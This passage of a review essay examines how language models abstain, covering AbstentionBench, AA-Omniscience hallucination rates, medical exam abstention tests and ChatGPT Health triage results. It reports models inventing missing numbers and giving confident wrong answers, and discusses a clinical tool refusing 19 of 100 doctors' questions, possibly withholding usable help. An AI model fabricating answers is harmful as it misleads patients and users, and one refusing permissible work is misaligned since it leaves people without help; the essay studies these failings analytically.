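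TAPS needs access to the model's internal activity or, if the developer uses semantic entropy instead, several answers to each question. It can only withhold an answer, whereas Abstain-R1 can say that y is undefined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested TAPS on factual questions that all have a reference answer, with no documents to read. A probe trained on such questions learns to predict when the model has a fact wrong, but it is an open question whether it would also react to a false premise or to a passage that lacks the answer.

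## How well general-purpose models abstain

Researchers tried most of these training methods on small models in controlled experiments. The assistants most people use are larger and trained for many purposes. AbstentionBench was the first large attempt to measure how often such models abstain when they should.

Kirichenko and colleagues chose 17 of 82 existing datasets on abstention, refusal and uncertainty, with questions ranging from search-engine queries to moral dilemmas. They made three more from well-known maths and science tests by taking problems that describe a situation before asking a question and deleting the description. In an invented example, a problem about buying pens might become "How much did Ana pay?", with no price or quantity. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to check whether a model abstains too often. Some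 datasets are split by type of question, which is probably why the TIAR paper counted 31.

The 20 models include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. They date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now several generations old, so their scores are a first measurement and weak evidence of how well today's models abstain.

The 20 models produced too many replies for people to read, so Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as an automatic judge. It received each question with a model's reply and output "yes" if the reply was an abstention and "no" otherwise. The judge was right on 88% of a sample of replies that people had labelled by hand.

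An error rate of 12% can substantially distort the scores. If the judge misread 12% of abstentions and 12% of definite answers, a model that abstained on 90% of questions would score about 80%, and one that abstained on 10% would score about 20%, making the models look more alike than they are. The real errors can't be spread so evenly, though, because the models scored close to zero on one dataset, which would be impossible if the judge mistook 12% of definite answers there for abstentions.

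### Which questions the models declined

The main measure is abstention recall, or how often a model abstains when it should. Recall was highest for questions with no known answer, and nearly perfect on one set of them. It was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out patient details. Models had trouble with questions with false premises, subjective questions and questions with missing details, and scores varied widely across datasets.

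One likely reason is that a model can recognise a question about the 2050 Olympics as unanswerable from the wording alone. To notice a missing detail, it has to work out what the answer depends on and then check whether the text includes it.

GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, but no model led on every dataset. For instance, o1 did better than GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises.

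Model size made almost no difference to abstention. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall, although larger models usually do better on ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy didn't consistently predict abstention either. More accurate models abstained more on the school maths problems with the description deleted, but less on FreshQA, where the unanswerable questions are those whose answers have changed since the models' training. Perhaps a model that has learned more facts has more out-of-date answers to give.

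### What each stage of training did

Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 to find out where abstention comes from. Tülu 3 is an open model built on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, and its developers released a copy after each stage of training.

The first stage, fine-tuning on example replies, raised recall in most scenarios but sharply lowered it for questions whose context lacks a key detail. The researchers suspect that the examples included few such questions. Recall again tended to rise in the second stage, in which the model learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. The third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (mostly maths and following precise instructions), lowered recall.

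They then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 comes from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects the reasoning training was meant to improve, although accuracy in those subjects rose. When a problem lacked a necessary number, the reasoning models often made one up.

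Giving models more room to reason didn't reliably improve abstention. The researchers cut off s1.1's working at five lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text). As the working got longer, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's model behaved the same way, while changing o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects.

Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim, but the results for four other models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* point in the same direction. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that reasoning training lowers abstention when it rewards only right answers. It is less certain whether reasoning itself lowers abstention. In RefusalBench, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer barely changed how often it identified a flaw.

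Kirichenko and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that describes when a model shouldn't answer. It raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision. They doubt that a prompt can repair a model's reasoning about uncertainty, and they may be right. But if a prompt makes a model abstain more often on the right questions, the model could already recognise some of them. AbstentionBench therefore measures a model's default behaviour as well as its ability to detect that something is missing.

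### When a caveat counts as abstaining

The judge follows AbstentionBench's broad definition, under which caveats and partial answers also count as abstentions. Consider three replies to the owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram:

| Reply | Abstention under the broad definition? |
|---|---|
| "Give her 100 mg." | No |
| "For a 20 kg dog that would be 100 mg, so check her weight first." | Probably yes |
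| "How much does she weigh?" | Yes |

The second reply is much safer than the first because it states its assumption, but an owner who skims it and has a 10 kg dog will give a double dose. A stricter judge might count this reply as an answer rather than an abstention, which would lower recall for every model that often hedges. Because the broad definition favors the models, their low scores are stronger evidence that they abstain poorly.

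On answerable questions, the same generosity can lower models' scores, because a right answer with a routine caveat can count as a needless abstention. This can't have happened very often, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high. Still, both recall and precision are needed to judge a model, because a developer could raise recall by training it to add a caveat to everything, and the problem would show up only in its precision.

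When the judge read the reasoning models' working as well as their final replies, recall rose because the working contained many more expressions of doubt. But precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose designers had trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own steps. A model trained this way also expresses doubt on the way to right answers.

### Facts the model may not have learned

Most of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions have no proper answer as posed. A model also needs to abstain when a question has an answer that the model never learned. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with the benchmark described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. According to the paper, a language model wrote the questions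 from academic and industry sources.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that never answers scores zero. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, which equals the gain from a right one, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By the end of October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54. Easier questions can't explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had just replaced the test with a harder version. Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy and corrects faulty ones, and models scored two points lower on it on average.

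The net score hides large differences in how models answer and abstain. The table shows results per 100 questions for four leading models on version 1.1, using figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The wrong-answer counts are approximations calculated from the published scores. The right-answer count for Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1 are also approximate. "Neither" covers abstentions and partial answers.

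| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 | 38 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score when a wrong answer loses one point, because Fable 5.1 gets 20 more questions right and 20 more wrong. If a wrong answer lost three points, Carbon would score about 46, Argon about 42, Opus 5.5 about 14 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Fable 5.1 comes first only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.55 points.

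Companies' positions on this measure have changed within a year. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's to accuracy. Anthropic's Claude models now lead on accuracy, and Google's have the lowest hallucination rates of any leading models.

### What a hallucination rate is a share of

A hallucination rate of 50% sounds as if half of a model's answers were wrong. For Opus 5.5, about 17 in every 82 answers are wrong, or 21%. The difference comes from the definition that Artificial Analysis uses:

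hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the percentage of questions the model failed to get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Carbon failed to get 42 of every 100 questions right and answered about 11% of those 42 wrongly, or four or five questions.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports 4.2% for Carbon on the same benchmark for which Artificial Analysis published 11%. Voss dates the lower figure to an update on 7 November, ten days after the 11% was published, so the score may have been revised. But 4.2% is also very close to the share of all questions that Carbon got wrong, and to the 4% rate of its predecessor, Argon. If it is a share of all questions, the matching figure for Opus 5.5 is 17%, and comparing Carbon's 4.2% with Opus's 50% would greatly exaggerate the gap.

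The definition can also make a model look more prone to hallucinate when it has only learned more. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40, for a rate of 20%. Its developers then teach it the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline. It still gives 10 wrong answers, but the rate rises to 33% because the denominator has shrunk from 50 to 30. This effect explains only a small part of the rise from Argon to Carbon, since Carbon also gave about twice as many wrong answers.

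A model can easily reach a very low rate without being useful. On the earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model whose accuracy was far below the best. It presumably declined to answer almost every question.

The rate can also depend on the quality of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% on the first version of the test, and four weeks later it was 4% on version 1.1. If some of the original questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer on file, fixing them would remove a large part of a cautious model's apparent errors. That can't fully explain the drop, because the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra barely changed, from 51% to 50%. A difference of a few points between two cautious models therefore means little.

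### Silence in the overall rankings

Kalai and colleagues complained that popular leaderboards give no credit for "I don't know". One of the best known, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, now gives a little. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and "non-hallucination" counts for 5%.

Non-hallucination can decide which model ranks first even though it makes up only 5% of the index. Carbon took first place in late October by 59 points to 58. If non-hallucination is 100 minus the hallucination rate, Carbon scored 89 and Opus 5.5 scored 50, a difference worth about two points on the index. Without that component, Carbon would probably have come second.

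By mid-November, three newer models had moved ahead of both on the index, with Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also had the two highest accuracy scores on AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A high rank on the index or in accuracy doesn't show that a model abstains well. Fable 5.1, for example, had the highest accuracy in October but answered more than a fifth of the questions wrong.

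### The same question every day

These benchmarks use questions chosen to be hard or impossible. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead asked leading chatbots the kind of questions the public might ask, repeating them every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. The questions range from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

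Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* does not score abstention separately, but two of its five criteria come close to measuring it. One covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits. The other covers whether the chatbot's information is current and whether it recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as current. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

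Under AbstentionBench's categories, the first failure is outdated knowledge and the second is a missing detail, where the user lives. Saying nothing would be a poor response to either. A chatbot can give the rule for each nation, ask which one the user means, or give the figure it has with a date and a warning. The caveat is part of a correct answer here, which is a good argument for AbstentionBench's broad definition of abstention.

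With only 22 questions, the study is too small to show how often chatbots fail in general. But by asking the same questions repeatedly, Full Fact found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A test that asks each question once would miss these, and so would a user, who sees one confident answer and has no reason to ask again. Repetition wouldn't, however, expose a chatbot that learned an old benefit rate and gave the same wrong figure every day for ten weeks.

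### Why the same model can rank high and low

How a measure treats abstention can reverse a ranking. The accuracy ranking of the four models in the table is Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Carbon, Argon. Ranking them by hallucination rate reverses this order. Accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, while correct answers affect the hallucination rate only by shrinking its denominator. The net score produces a third order, with Carbon first.

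How well a model abstains also depends on what is missing. AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can judge if it remembers a fact, while the altered maths problems in AbstentionBench test whether it notices that a number has been deleted, which a good memory doesn't help with. A model with the first skill may not have the second. AbstentionBench scores ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another, which shows how specific these skills are.

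AA-Omniscience tests recall, so its results may not carry over to an assistant that searches the web. Many obscure facts are easy to look up, and a model that guesses when relying on memory may do well once it can search. The important test is then whether it abstains when the search finds nothing. In the over-searching experiments, access to search changed some models' abstention rates far more than others', so a ranking made without search may not hold when models can search.

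Long conversations add difficulties that single questions don't. If a model invents a detail in its first reply, that detail becomes part of the input for its next reply, and the user may build on it too. A model's stated confidence can also drift during a conversation, as it did in *Not One Belief*, so a confidence threshold that works for the first question may be wrong by the tenth.

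## Medical questions where abstaining is allowed

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can order a test or ask a colleague, but someone sitting a medical exam can't. Each question lists several options, one of which is right, so the best policy is always to pick one. The score therefore can't show whether a model would recognise a question it should leave unanswered. A model can also find the right option by ruling out the others, but a patient provides no such list.

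MedQA, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its questions from the US medical licensing exam. The top scores on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard had reached about 96% by April 2026, and the company no longer tests new models on the benchmark.

Researchers have turned such exams into tests of abstention in two ways, which call for different skills. One is to delete the right option. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes a question about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually corrects itself, so the right option is "Reassurance", which the altered version replaces with "None of the other answers". The question still contains all the evidence needed to rule out the remaining treatments, given knowledge of the condition.

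The other way is to delete part of the question. In an invented variation, "Reassurance" stays on the list, but the question no longer says whether the baby's foot is flexible or stiff. A stiff foot may need treatment, so even an expert should examine the baby before choosing.

Replying "none of these" to the first version is answer triggering in its original sense, since the model has to detect that none of the candidate answers is correct. In the second version, the model should abstain because there is too little evidence. A model could do well on one version and poorly on the other.

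### Removing a key detail

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a test built from 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question has four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without its most important detail. To remove that detail, GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts, picked the one whose absence would most hinder a reader, and rewrote the question without it. The original right answer stays among the options and still counts as right.

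The table shows results for some of the models on MedQA when they answered directly, without seeing worked examples. The accuracy figures are for the versions without an abstain option.

| Model | Right, full question | Right, detail removed | Abstains, full question | Abstains, detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 56% | 3% | 4% |
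| Phi-4 | 69% | 54% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 48% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 43% | 38% | 49% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53% | 45% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26% | 23% | 41% | 39% |

Most of these models rarely abstained, and size made no consistent difference. Qwen2.5-7B abstained far more often than the 14B version or the smallest version, which abstained on 9% of complete questions. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, almost never abstained. Qwen3-0.6B abstained often, but no more often when a detail was missing, so its abstentions don't show that it could detect missing information.

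The 0% abstention rates for the GPT models may be a recording problem. The tables list 0% for these models even in the versions without an abstain option, where the other models have a dash. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy also fell from 54% to 41% when the researchers added the option, yet the table shows no abstentions.

Machcha and colleagues' main finding is that offering an abstain option makes models more uncertain than removing information does. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which keeps more options on the list when a model is less sure. But adding an abstain option also makes the list longer. MedQA questions have five options, or six with the added one, so a model that can't rule anything out goes from a set of five to a set of six without becoming any less certain. It is fairer to compare the share of the options that each model keeps:

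| Model | Full question | Abstain option added | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 of 5 (39%) | 2.05 of 6 (34%) | 2.65 of 5 (53%) |
| Phi-4 | 2.06 of 5 (41%) | 2.50 of 6 (42%) | 2.71 of 5 (54%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.32 of 5 (46%) | 2.70 of 6 (45%) | 2.74 of 5 (55%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.26 of 5 (65%) | 4.59 of 6 (76%) | 3.73 of 5 (75%) |

By this measure, removing the detail had the larger effect in 18 of the 21 models tested under these conditions, so the finding seems to come mostly from the longer list. Models also abstained more when they had the option, but they couldn't abstain without it.

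Machcha and colleagues say that prompting helped little, which is true on average, but worked examples greatly changed how often some models abstained. With full questions, abstaining was never the right answer in the examples, and Qwen3-14B's abstention rate fell from 22% to 1%. With a detail removed, the researchers made abstaining the right answer in about a quarter of the examples, and Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 13% to 29%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 49% to 22%. These models seem to have partly copied the rate of abstention in the examples.

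The paper also reports that Qwen models abstain slightly less when they reason before answering, in line with AbstentionBench, but the published numbers don't support this. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AMBOSS "with thinking" is 45.79%, the average of its scores without and with worked examples (36.71% and 54.86%). Its abstention rate with a detail removed, 23.29%, is also the average of the two corresponding rates. The same is true of most of the paper's other AMBOSS figures, so the "thinking" column probably reflects worked examples rather than reasoning.

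It is also unclear how often the models should have abstained. GPT-4.1 still got 69% of the questions right after the key detail was removed, so answering them all would score better than abstaining on them all unless a wrong answer lost more than about 2.2 points. The prompt also told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it, which discourages abstaining.

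A human check of 49 questions, each with a detail removed, gives better evidence. Annotators judged that an expert would abstain, ask for more information or order tests on 38 of them. The Qwen models whose replies they compared abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the 11 that an expert could still answer. Abstention recall was therefore 13% and precision 71%, though the precision is based on only seven abstentions.

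### Removing the right answer

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) used a test with a confusingly similar name, MedQAbstain, in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. They replaced the correct option in existing exam questions with "I abstain", so any other choice is wrong, and told the models that abstaining was a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. They also varied the wrong options and the type of input, and asked the models how confident they were.

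Leading models rarely abstained in any of these conditions, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. This result is the most telling because recognizing that a question is missing takes no medical knowledge. A model may guess the question from the options, but a patient's treatment shouldn't be based on such a guess.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, ran a larger experiment of this type with 17 models and three sets of questions. The sets were MedQA, the MedMCQA entrance exam questions, and the Clinical Challenges from the medical journal JAMA, which present complicated real cases with the question "What would you do next?" They used 1,200 questions from each set, or 400 for the two OpenAI models.

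They first measured how often a model picked the right option from a list with one, two or three wrong ones. They then replaced the right option with "None of the above". The table shows the results with three wrong options, where guessing at random would be right 25% of the time in either version.

| Model | MedQA: picks the right answer | MedQA: picks "None" | JAMA: picks the right answer | JAMA: picks "None" |
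|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 74.0% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 79.1% | 41.3% | 67.2% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.1% | 78.2% | 52.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 77.0% | 36.8% | 61.3% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72.9% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 68.8% | 24.3% | 58.7% | 19.5% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 29.4% | 6.3% | 30.5% | 7.3% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.0% | 38.4% | 52.5% | 26.0% |

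On the JAMA cases, the average model rejected a list of wrong answers about as often as random guessing would. Some models did much worse, which suggests a bias against the "None" option as well as a lack of knowledge. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average rate for "None" by 2.4 percentage points on the JAMA cases and 8.5 on MedMCQA, but it lowered Llama-3.1 8B's rate on MedQA by 25 points, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

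Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two rates the "humility deficit" and conclude that it grows with model size. On the JAMA cases, it was 0.4 points for Llama-3.2 1B and 35.5 for Llama-3.1 70B. But the small model's deficit was low because it did badly on both tasks. It picked the right answer 24.4% of the time and "None" 24.0% of the time, about what random guessing would give. Much of the growth in the gap comes from larger models knowing more medicine. The deficit is therefore a poor measure of humility, since it would also shrink if a model lost medical knowledge.

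The pattern isn't universal either. The four Qwen-3 models chose "None" more often as they got larger, from 25.2% to 34.4% on the JAMA cases, and the gap hardly changed. GPT-5.2, the most accurate model, also chose "None" most often on those cases.

Adding wrong options lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy more when the right answer was missing than when it was listed. When it was missing, the model chose "None" for 83.8% of the JAMA cases with one wrong option and 50.7% with three. Guo and colleagues interpret declines like this as growing avoidance of abstention. A simpler explanation for most of this decline is that each added option gives the model another chance to choose wrongly. If it rejected each wrong option 83.8% of the time, independently of the others, it would reject all three only 59% of the time.

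### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

Other versions of CLEAR replaced the right answer with "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" about 25% of the time and "I need assistance" about 20%, compared with 51% for "None of the above". Averages over all the models followed the same order.

Guo and colleagues argue that all three phrases serve to avoid a wrong answer, so a consistent model would choose them equally often. They suspect that models favor wording that gives them more authority, and attribute this to training on human ratings, which can reward agreeable replies. They didn't test either explanation.

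"None of the above" and "I don't know" also mean different things. If a model can determine that the baby's foot needs only reassurance, "None of the above" is true when reassurance isn't an option, but "I don't know" is false, so some of the drop is reasonable. Choosing a wrong treatment instead is harder to excuse, although when the best next step is missing from a JAMA case, one of the other steps may be a defensible second choice. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how close the wrong options were to the right one.

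Their last experiment offered both phrases, which separates the two skills better. The models were to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every option, and "I don't know" if they weren't certain enough to make a diagnosis. On average, they chose "I don't know" for only 5% of the JAMA cases and a wrong answer for 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on each of the three sets. Since it often chose wrong answers, it must have been either overconfident or not reporting its uncertainty, and its choices alone don't show which.

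According to the paper's summary, just including "I don't know" as an option increases the number of wrong answers. That was true of some models, but others gave fewer wrong answers. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. With 400 questions, that is a change of about 12 and 8 answers, which could easily be chance.

CLEAR never removes evidence from a question, so a low score on it doesn't show that a model would fail to notice a missing test result. A low score on MedAbstain doesn't show that a model would pick a treatment from a list of bad ones, because MedAbstain never removes the right option.

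Another approach is to change the scoring instead of the cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a benchmark of 200 cases in which a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Claude Fable 5 led on the main measure, although Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy. With this scoring, no one has to decide in advance which cases are unanswerable. But because the gains and losses are equal, a confident answer scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and that threshold is low for a diagnosis.

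### A tool for doctors that declines

All these tests use questions written for exams or journals. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026, *Nature Medicine*) used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its internal GPT model during routine care. The study compared three general models with two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and with the AI summaries in Google Search.

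Twelve American doctors rated the replies without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors scored each reply from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The general models scored highest, and UpToDate Expert AI scored lowest. It also declined 19 of the 100 questions, while Google declined 6 and the others declined between 1 and 3 each.

The ranking may depend on how the raters scored those refusals, which the researchers' published replies to reviewers don't specify. If they left refusals out, the published averages describe the answers each system gave. If each refusal scored 1 on everything, the averages for the remaining answers would be quite different:

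| System | Questions declined | Published average | Average for answers, if refusals scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1–3 | 3.62 | 3.65–3.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1–3 | 3.54 | 3.57–3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1–3 | 3.52 | 3.55–3.60 |
| Google AI Overview | 6 | 3.27 | 3.41 |
| OpenEvidence | 1–3 | 3.24 | 3.26–3.31 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 19 | 3.17 | 3.68 |

In that case, UpToDate Expert AI would move from last place to roughly level with Gemini on the questions it answered. OpenEvidence would stay well behind because it declined so few questions.

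Refusals appear to have lowered the score. When Vishwanath and colleagues later sorted the raters' comments on low-scoring replies, they had to exclude refusals, which implies that some refusals had received low scores. In the remaining comments, they counted 20 faults for UpToDate Expert AI, 21 for GPT-5.2, 19 for Claude and 52 for OpenEvidence. Comments were optional, so these counts are only a rough guide.

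Even if UpToDate Expert AI's answers were as good as Gemini's, the comparison wouldn't be quite fair, because it may have declined the hardest questions while the general models answered nearly all of them. A fair test would compare the systems at the same coverage, for instance by withholding each general model's 19 least confident answers.

In defense of UpToDate Expert AI, declining may be safer than giving an unsupported answer, especially for a reference tool that doctors expect to rely on. One of the journal's anonymous reviewers said that such tools look things up in curated medical sources and aren't designed to answer every free-form question. The same reviewer complained that the first draft didn't assess uncertainty or appropriate deferral, so the researchers added the refusal rates as a stand-in for both.

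Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts, which is some evidence that the tool was no safer for declining more often. But harmful replies were rare, and 100 questions are too few to detect a modest difference. A count of harmful statements would also miss the harm a refusal can do when a doctor needs an answer quickly.

A refusal rate also doesn't show why a system declined. UpToDate Expert AI may have found nothing relevant in its sources, which would be a good reason. It may also have rejected requests outside its purpose. The questions came from doctors who had chosen to ask a general chatbot, and the scoring guide allowed for requests for text written for patients, which a reference tool might not be built to produce. Hidden instructions from the developer could also have contributed to the refusals, since the researchers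 could only use the product through its website.

If the general models correctly answered most of the 19 questions that UpToDate Expert AI declined, then UpToDate Expert AI was withholding help that doctors could have used. If the general models' answers to those questions were worse than usual, declining them was at least partly justified.

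## Medical triage: answering, asking for more, or handing over

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Nurses do it at the entrance to an emergency department, and a chatbot does it when someone describes a pain and asks whether it can wait until Monday. Triage produces a level of urgency, not a diagnosis. A system that can't distinguish a heart attack from a blood clot in the lung can still give the right answer, because a patient with either should go to hospital at once.

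Under-triage, recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, can delay life-saving treatment. Over-triage, recommending more urgent care than necessary, wastes the patient's time and perhaps money, and fills waiting rooms that sicker people need. Someone who gets no recommendation still has to decide whether to go to hospital while the illness continues. Many scoring schemes give an abstention zero points, as if it had no consequences, but a patient may take the lack of a recommendation as a sign that nothing is wrong and stay at home.

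### What each reply costs

Suppose a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes has been very thirsty all day, is urinating a lot and feels slightly sick. He may have diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin causes acids called ketones to build up in the blood, or he may just have high blood sugar, which is less urgent. A home ketone test would help tell the two apart.

The penalties here are invented. The system loses 100 points if it tells him to see a doctor in a day or two and he has ketoacidosis, and 5 if it sends him to hospital and he doesn't have it. It loses 1 point for the delay when it asks for a ketone reading, and 2 when it hands him over to a nurse. For simplicity, we assume that the reading or the nurse always shows whether he has ketoacidosis. If the system gives no advice, he is equally likely to go to hospital or wait, whatever his condition.

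| Chance of ketoacidosis | Advise waiting | Send to hospital | Ask for a reading | Hand over to a nurse | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 30 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 16.8 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 45.3 |

The system should advise waiting in the first row, ask for more information in the second and send him to hospital in the third. Asking is best whenever the chance of ketoacidosis is between 1% and 80%. If he has no ketone test at home, asking won't help, so in the second row the system should hand him over to the nurse. If no nurse is free until morning and the wait adds 10 points, it should send him to hospital.

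Giving no advice is never best, because its penalty is the average of the first two columns and so can't be lower than both. It could be best if patients had a good sense of how ill they were.

Sending everyone to hospital isn't a safe default either. If one user in 200 has ketoacidosis, sending all 200 incurs 995 penalty points for needless visits, while telling them all to wait incurs 100. The comparison depends on the assumed penalties, though. When the system can't ask for more information or hand over, the general decision rule is to send a patient to hospital if the probability of an emergency is above about 5%. If the penalty for a missed emergency were 1,000 points instead of 100, that threshold would fall to about 0.5%.

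### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it two days later. Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

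Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote two vignettes for each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They made 16 versions of each vignette by varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the vignette included a misleading remark, such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious. This produced 960 responses.

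Three doctors had independently chosen the right level of urgency for each vignette, using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the other half, where only one level was right:

| Right level | Vignettes | Responses | Right | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
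| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The result in the last row made headlines. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health told patients to see a doctor within a day or two.

The over-triage in the first row is less worrying than it looks, because most of these responses were only one level too high and none sent the patient to an emergency department. Many were also reasonable. When a young man with a sore throat had a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health always told him to stay at home. Without the test result, it sent him to a doctor in 13 of 16 responses. A doctor could do the missing test, so the recommendation was partly a way to get more information. The prompt allowed no other way to get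 it, and the doctors judged "monitor at home" to be the right answer in both versions.

### Four vignettes behind the emergency figure

The four emergency vignettes cover only two scenarios, an asthma attack and the diabetic ketoacidosis case from the cost example. The supplement from Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that 28 of the 33 errors came from the asthma scenario, 13 with test results and 15 without. The other 5 all came from the ketoacidosis version with blood tests.

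In the asthma case, a man had used his inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health identified his slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

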